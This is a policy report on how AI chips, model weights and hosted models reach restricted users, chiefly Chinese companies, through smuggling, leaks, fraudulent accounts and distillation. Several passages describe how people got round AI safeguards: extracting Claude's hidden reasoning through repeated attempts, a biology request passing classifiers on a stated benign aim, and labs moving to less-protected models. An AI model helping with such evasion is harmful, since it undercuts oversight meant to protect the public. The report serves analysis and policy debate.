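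### What Nvidia may sell to China

The US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and widened the rule a year later. Nvidia designed weaker chips for its Chinese customers that stayed under the limits, the last of which was the H20. The US restricted the H20 too in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

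In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much faster chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January 2026. Officials consider each application for the H200 and similar chips on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Sales to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and those that enter the country on their way to China incur a 25 per cent tariff. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, and Trump never agreed to let Nvidia sell China the generation in between.

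Few of Nvidia's H200 chips have reached China, in large part because Beijing wants Chinese companies to use home-made processors and issues import licences one at a time. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent received some in August. Most of the chips Washington had let them buy, apparently up to 100,000 each, still had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

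Reuters, as quoted by Financial Express, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number looks too high. Several smuggling cases imply a price of about $25,000 for the slightly older H100. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, and shipments had been tiny until July.

### Counting smuggled chips

Many Chinese buyers went to smugglers instead. The most thorough attempt to count what they got is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, and gives a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's computing power. Based on Epoch's other figures, the low one would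 be about a fifth and the high one more than half.

Epoch estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China using evidence from both ends of the trade, where chips leave the legal supply chain and where they reach buyers. At the export end, the researchers added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it for undetected smuggling. Their central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of all smuggling comes to light.

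Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers there had talked to reporters. For its estimate from the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely number of chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added some for buyers who didn't use a dealer. The median estimate was 530,000 from the export end and 700,000 from the Chinese end.

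Much of the range's width comes from uncertainty about how much smuggling is detected. If a tenth is detected, the real total is ten times the known one, but if four-fifths is, the real total is only a quarter larger. Epoch says the evidence isn't enough to tell which is closer. Two cases also make up about 90 per cent of the 282,000. One involves servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of them reached China.

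Epoch then averaged the two methods, which narrowed the range, perhaps too much, because some of the same chips appear in both. The total is close to earlier estimates from the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. But ChinaTalk started from CNAS's estimate, and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method, so the three estimates are not independent.

Customs data provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures seldom match, but this gap is very large, and Chinese importers had little reason to hide goods that were legal to sell in China.

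### The hair dryer

The account of the Super Micro scheme below comes from prosecutors, in the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, published in March 2026. They did not name the buyer, but Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg, identifies it as OBON, a company in Bangkok.

Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told OBON's executives what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to OBON in South-East Asia. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The accused and OBON's executives forged records showing OBON as the end user so that Super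 Micro would approve the orders.

OBON bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that most of the servers it ordered for the accused ended up in China. They give a value only for the servers that went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million.

The scheme was most exposed during inspections. The accused set out thousands of non-working replica servers, including some in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Before the Commerce Department sent an officer in December, surveillance cameras filmed a broker named Ting-Wei Sun and another man using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. This method was already public. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of Congress cited a December 2024 report by the news site The Information that smugglers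 were putting the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before inspections.

Checking OBON's purchases against available data-centre capacity might have exposed the scheme sooner. Officials say that the purchases needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space, which OBON didn't have, and all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity and "not a 'red flag' to be feared". Nvidia has a commercial interest in that view, but start-ups do often order equipment before they have somewhere to put it.

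### Charges and convictions

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the charges against them remain allegations. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior management knew nothing of the scheme.

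Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centred on Texas, has also produced convictions. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s with false shipping papers, and received more than $50 million from China to pay for them. Epoch counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. Those would be worth perhaps $45 million, so a large share of the $160 million worth may never have arrived.

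Two other men in the investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, were still contesting the charges in March 2026, according to The Wire China. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, SANDKYAN. The Justice Department announced the cases on the day that Trump approved sales to China of the H200, one of the chips Hsu had smuggled.

The newest large case has been charged but not proven. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest on 1 October of Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors say he told manufacturers that his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports then needed no licence, and had freight companies send them on to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to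 China* (2026) reports that their evidence includes a purchase order for 27 servers costing $7.6 million and a packing list showing shipment to Kuala Lumpur. One of Lui's alleged partners later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

The sales date from 2023 and 2024, but Lui's name is not on the list that Epoch published in April 2026. If the charges hold up, smugglers moved $300 million of servers without any public trace for about two years. That is a reason to think Epoch's count of known cases is well short of the total.

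Smugglers have had little to fear from the courts so far. In June 2026 a judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Meanwhile, dealers in China can charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

### Renting instead of buying

None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rent. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that from October 2023 a company headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, even for a data centre abroad, but apparently could still rent time on chips that others owned. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but customers who could rent them had less reason to risk smuggling.

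In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), equal to about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Data centres that already rent out more have 90 days to get a licence, so the effects won't show before 2027.

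The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. OBON and Lui's alleged customers were in countries on that list. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states that American-owned recipients are exempt if they report monthly. Malaysia has also said its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which should make a mismatch like OBON's easier to spot.

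The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres, which is enough for many commercial jobs. But training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and linking the sites would bring them under the limit.

### Has the leak defeated the purpose?

Epoch estimates that the total stock of chips smuggled into China roughly equaled what xAI, a major American AI company, had at the end of 2025. A single Chinese company with all of those chips could have trained a leading model, but they were spread among many buyers, who often took a few hundred at a time.

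The case that the controls still limit China rests on how much more computing power the rest of the world has. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 9 per cent of the world's total, smuggled chips included, since 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. American supply has since grown greatly. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, which is about as much computing power as all of China had nine months earlier.

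Chinese factories could not make up for the chips that the controls blocked. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, reportedly produced 200,000 of its main model in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, most of them deliberately weakened.

The controls also made computing power more expensive. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which together had the power of about 220,000 H100s. That works out at some $82,000 per H100-equivalent, over three times the price of a real H100. Even at double the manufacturer's price, a smuggled H100 was much better value than a legal H20, which helps to explain why the black market grew. (The comparison is a little unfair to the H20, whose fast memory makes it better at running finished models than its raw speed suggests.)

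The opposing case is that China has learned to manage with the chips it has. DeepSeek built a competitive model on weakened chips, and the best Chinese models remain only months behind the best American ones. James describes Chinese-made chips taking over the Chinese market while Nvidia waited for permission to sell. Nvidia says Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers no longer need smuggled hardware, although it said so while defending itself against complaints about smuggling. The best evidence is Beijing's reluctance to admit H200s, since a government whose companies were desperate for chips would be unlikely to hold them up at the border.

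China might turn away American chips even while its companies were short of them, if it cared more about building its own industry than about the next year or two. The companies' behaviour suggests that they were still short. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips during the three months when Washington banned the H20. Even Chinese universities on an American blacklist have obtained Nvidia's products (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*).

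A smuggled chip works for years, like the milling machines in Leningrad, but it loses its relative value much faster. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so smugglers would have to expand at that rate to keep supplying the same share. Smuggling grew faster than that in 2025, when Epoch's central estimate was three times the one for 2024. But most of the large schemes now before the courts date from 2024 and 2025, and chip exports to the countries they went through now need licences.

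## How have people reached AI models they were not meant to have?

Someone who buys a smuggled chip still has to train a leading AI model, and many people go after a finished one instead. If they get a copy of its weights, they can keep using it whatever the owner does, but if they only get into a hosted model, the owner can cut them off on noticing. People who can get neither the weights nor hosted access may still train their own model on a better model's answers, or download an open-weight model.

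### Weights that got out

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to the files. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on an ordinary laptop. Meta sent takedown notices, but it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. That July Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, which left little reason to keep restricting the first.

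In January 2024 an anonymous user put another model online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was Mistral's and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy.

Both models leaked without a break-in, because Meta and Mistral had sent the whole file to outsiders and had to trust everyone who received it, much as Fortra did with Cobalt Strike. A company that keeps its weights on its own computers avoids that problem but still has to keep thieves out. RAND's 2024 study, which sorted attackers into five classes, recommended storing every copy on a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access to them. RAND thought that ordinary good practice would stop amateurs, but that keeping out the strongest state agencies would take much more investment over several years.

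A leading model's size gives it some protection against theft. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers), according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At one byte each, that is 2.8 terabytes, which takes about six hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, and anyone watching the outgoing traffic might well notice. But a thief who spread the copying over three months would take only about 31 gigabytes a day, and criminals do get away with thefts of roughly the same total size. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the hacking group ShinyHunters taking more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider.

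An owner that detects the theft of its model's weights still can't stop the thief from using them. Running a large model requires expensive servers, which are a bigger obstacle for an individual than for a state. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are poor evidence of how often states succeed in stealing weights, because a spy agency would keep a stolen model to itself.

### Mythos on Discord

People can gain unauthorized access to a hosted model without copying its weights. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it only to some 40 companies and other institutions so that they could repair their software first. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Tech Brew (2026) reports that members of a private group on Discord, a chat service, gained access to the model on the day it was announced.

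A group of users reached Anthropic's AI model Mythos after guessing where to find it, partly from details that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article that draws on Bloomberg. The Next Web says that the members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later, but Bloomberg reported that they had not used it for cyberattacks. Although the Fortune headline says the model was leaked, nothing suggests that they had the weights.

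Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. It seems to have learned of the group from a journalist, even though the owner of a hosted model can log every request. Once an owner knows about intruders like these, it can shut them out, and they keep only the answers they saved.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Even if each of 3,000 people had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them did. Lindner also guessed that China must have got in if a Discord group could. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos (to train another model on its answers) and no malicious hacking with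 it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company had apparently missed the Discord group for two weeks.

The vetting still limited unauthorised access to a handful of people, whereas a general release would have given the model to anyone with an account. OpenAI similarly offers a specialised model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations, including British banks, according to the accountancy body ICAEW.

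### Accounts under false names

Most people who want a hosted model that its owner won't sell them need only an account. Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but resellers provide access. They open accounts in bulk under false identities, often with fake or stolen payment cards, and pass their customers' requests through those accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Others use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense.

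The September report on misuse, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives some idea of who uses these routes. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters took a key from a victim and used it for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. A Chinese app studio accessed Claude through resellers and used it to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

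Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such access is. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that a company sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid being watched. The cases therefore overrepresent careless people, as court records of chip smuggling do.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks with automated hacking tools. The attackers combined the tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* ("UK records rise in AI-driven cyberattacks since September"). UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the tools mostly searched for simple weaknesses,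 such as easily guessed passwords. Attackers don't need the best models for that, so these attacks are weak evidence of whether controls keep the best models from criminals. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported that underground markets were selling custom models, hacking services and models whose safeguards no longer worked.

A model's owner can close a fraudulent account at once, and a company whose key has been stolen can cancel it. Knowing who the users are is harder. When the June 2026 order required Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners, the company could not quickly tell them from Americans and had to switch the models off for everyone. By September, Anthropic could require accounts that looked like resellers, or that seemed to be in an unsupported country, to verify their identity or lose access.

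### What the filters miss in biology

Someone who reaches a model through a false account may still not be able to use all its capabilities. Hosted models have safeguards, including classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Users sometimes get past these safeguards, but the safeguards can also push them towards weaker models. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher, connecting from a country the company doesn't serve, who was studying how a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with its weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical.

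The classifiers had less effect on other work. One reseller's customer used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other users redesigned toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, and met little resistance. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known mass-casualty weapons, not to judge the intentions of experts.

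Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't separate drug research from weapons research, and that it can safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only to vetted users. The same report gives some reason to doubt how well vetting will work. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, the company found about 35 research efforts by people who had already got round its regional block. Most of this work was ordinary civilian science. A vetting programme will have to check laboratories as well as email addresses, and an expert at a respectable institute can pass that check, as Bruce Ivins presumably would have.

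### Training on the answers

A laboratory can also try to match a rival's model by training on its answers. In distillation, researchers send a strong model many tasks, save the answers and train a weaker model to answer in the same way. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A small number of answers can be enough to teach simple skills. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 teaching the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is especially valuable for training, so Anthropic now shows users only a summary of it.

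American companies ban their competitors from doing this. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of it in a February 2026 memo to a committee of Congress. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

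The September report named seven laboratories and gave much higher counts for most of them. The daily averages in this table are simple divisions.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
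| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Of the other two, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own resale service behind a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the answers. In ten days Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts.

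Exposure doesn't seem to have discouraged Alibaba. At most 28.8 million of its 151 million exchanges came before 5 June, so at least 122 million came in the eight weeks after. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate Anthropic had reported to the senators. Part of the rise may be due to Anthropic later finding accounts it had missed.

Campaigns on this scale are easier to detect than a single user with a false name. At Alibaba's peak, some 3,500 accounts were generating nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each, many of them alike. Ending a campaign is harder than detecting it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests to get Claude's reasoning out. Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the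 few that had worked. Repeated attempts succeeded, as they do for gun buyers in Chicago, because a banned user had to do little more than open another account. The model's owner also cannot take back answers that a laboratory has already saved.

Safeguards have diverted some of the effort to other models without stopping it. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, but gave up after the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker protection.

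### Accusations and replies

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, payment patterns and other account data that in some cases led to named researchers. Outsiders can't check that evidence. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses and wants Congress to penalise them and tighten chip controls, so it has reasons to present its findings as strongly as it can.

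The American government supports the accusation. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said in a memo that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, five of them also on Anthropic's list. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these firms' strategy, according to CyberScoop, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to MeriTalk. But Anthropic shares its evidence with the authorities, so the agencies' view may not be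 independent.

The six companies did not immediately respond to reporters, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. The Chinese government has replied several times. On 27 July, after American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the charges lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. In September the ministry threatened to retaliate against any penalties, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

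The charge of a double standard has some force. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, and one suit seeks more than $3 billion. Anthropic says the copying was fair use. But a double standard wouldn't mean that distillation didn't happen. The ministry's one real argument on that point was that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. That argument is weak if Anthropic is right that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

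*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who says that Chinese companies have advanced by other means and that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months after the article appeared.

It is much less clear how much of the quality of Chinese models comes from distillation. Anthropic claims that their progress depends on distillation "in significant part", and that this strengthens the case for chip controls because both the copying and the training need chips. Nobody outside the laboratories has measured the effect. If Anthropic is right about the size of the effect, distillation also weakens chip controls, because a laboratory that trains a model on a rival's answers needs less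 computing power than one that starts from scratch.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who can't get an American model can usually download an open-weight Chinese one instead. For most users, this substitution breaks no rule. How much they lose by switching depends on how far the open-weight models are behind the American ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October. In July the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

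These estimates come from different tests, so the difference between four months and seven may not mean much. Comparisons also understate the gap if they leave out closed models available only to vetted customers.

The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July, just before Moonshot released its weights. In one of the two main exercises in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models had to write exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The best earlier open-weight model had scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, an exploit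 that lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models finished six or seven times in ten. Cody also gives GPT-5.5 a score of one in ten, so by July an open-weight model had apparently equalled a leading American model from a few months earlier. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, because a model that succeeds once in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

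The simulation was easier than a real attack because the testers gave the models initial access to the network (TechInformed) and nobody was defending it (The Decoder). The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone had directed it and given it access to the network.

They had also switched off the American models' safeguards to find out the most those models could do. This comparison suits a vetted customer, who may get a model with fewer restrictions, but not someone with an ordinary account, whose requests the safeguards may block. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap is therefore smaller for an outsider than the scores suggest, and a criminal might well do better with Kimi K3 than with a stronger model that keeps refusing.

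Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities even when the answers it was trained on hardly touch on them. But Kimi K3's weak score on exploits suggests that, if Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, the model had not acquired most of Claude's skill at writing exploits by July.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it or see who is using it. The British institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder, but adds that the same lack of control lets honest users keep their data private and rely on a model that nobody can change or shut down. Some developers also build in few safeguards. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught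 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

For some attacks, a lag of a few months hardly matters. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that the newer GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The attacker doesn't need a model that can find the flaw, because the published fix shows where it is.

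## Which past cases does an AI model resemble?

Cody compares AI models with encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has preferred a nuclear comparison. He told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating AI, as the historian Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Each comparison fits part of the subject, but AI chips, downloadable weights and hosted models respond quite differently to restrictions, so each needs its own precedent.

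### What decided the earlier cases

Whether restrictions work depends heavily on whether people can copy the tool for free. Once PGP reached the internet, anyone with a copy could make more, but a milling machine in Leningrad could not be copied that way. When a tool can't be freely copied, much depends on how many suppliers are willing to sell. Closing two suppliers in 1995 badly hurt American methamphetamine producers, but Russia could turn to China for chips.

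Some tools need continuing service. Spyware, for example, needs updates when phone makers fix the flaws it uses, so the supplier can make it less useful by ending that service. Other tools need skill that the buyer may lack, as Libya lacked the skill to use its centrifuges and Aum Shinrikyo lacked the skill to use its germs. How long a control lasts depends partly on whether the authorities can detect attempts to get round it and how fast substitutes appear.

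The table applies these six features to the past cases and to AI. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Free to copy? | Suppliers | Continuing supply or service? | Skill needed | Attempts visible? | Substitutes | Main effect on determined actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption, 1990s | Yes | Hundreds | No | Low | Rarely | Already there | Little |
| Commercial spyware | Yes, but copies go stale | Dozens | Yes | Low, with the vendor's help | Sometimes | Other vendors, soon | Higher cost, some delay |
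| Pirated attack tools | Yes | Anyone with a copy | No | Moderate | Often, through servers | Already there | Higher cost |
| Machine tools for the Soviet Union | No | A few firms in several countries | Some | High | Rarely | After years | Delay |
| Chips for Russian weapons | No | Many | Yes, new chips | Moderate | Partly, in customs data | Within two years | Higher cost, lower quality |
| Uranium centrifuges | Designs only | Few | Some | High | Sometimes | After years or decades | Delay, and some gave up |
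| Biological weapons | Yes, microbes grow | Few for dangerous strains | No | High | Rarely | Explosives, at once | Few controls, but most failed anyway |
| Methamphetamine chemicals, 1995 | No | Two large ones | Yes, more chemicals | Moderate | Often | After about 18 months | Delay |
| Guns in Chicago | No | Many small sellers | Ammunition | Low | Sometimes | Other weapons, at once | Higher cost, delay |
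| AI chips | No | A few designers, one main manufacturer | Little | High | Partly | Weaker chips now, equal ones slowly | Higher cost, fewer chips |
| Downloadable weights | Yes | A few publishers, then anyone | No | Low | No | Other open models, at once | None after publication |
| Hosted models | No, but answers can train a copy | A few leading firms | Yes | Low | Yes, by the owner | Within months | Higher cost, interrupted access |

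Nine past cases are too few to show which feature matters most. Even if each feature had only two values, there would be 64 combinations. The cases also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as how many governments joined the control. The campaign against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike showed that free copying doesn't defeat a control by itself.

Vermeer's 2024 RAND study made a similar comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Its criteria included how hard each field was to enter and whether it involved physical assets that someone could control. Encryption was the only one of the four without such assets, and Vermeer treats it as a cautionary tale. In Vermeer's view, rules on knowledge and software are often necessary, but effective controls have mostly focused on physical things. Vermeer therefore thinks parts of the nuclear system could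 be useful for AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track.

### Chips and milling machines

AI chips fit that description best, and their closest match in the table is the machine tools that Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union. Few firms make the best versions of either product, neither can be copied for free, both last for years, and sellers of both have lied on export forms. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) liken chips to uranium because a large model and a nuclear explosion both need finite physical inputs. Chips are harder to detect than uranium, however, because they are not radioactive, an objection that Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

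A shipyard can still make propellers with one in ten of the milling machines it wants, but a laboratory with one in ten of the chips it wants has to train a weaker model or train the same one later. Leaks therefore weaken a control on chips less than a control on milling machines.

How much later a restricted developer can build the same model depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. On that trend, a developer with an eighth of a rival's computing power could match the rival's present model in two years without buying more chips. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and argue that export controls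 cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Controls probably can't stop any particular model from spreading eventually, but that leaves open how long they could delay it.

Chatham House likewise gives "algorithmic adaptation" as one reason why chips are not a permanent chokepoint, along with poor enforcement and a growing grey market. Renting is another reason, because a Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia, whereas a shipyard in Leningrad could not use a milling machine in Japan. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists cloud computing among the ways China gets round chip controls.

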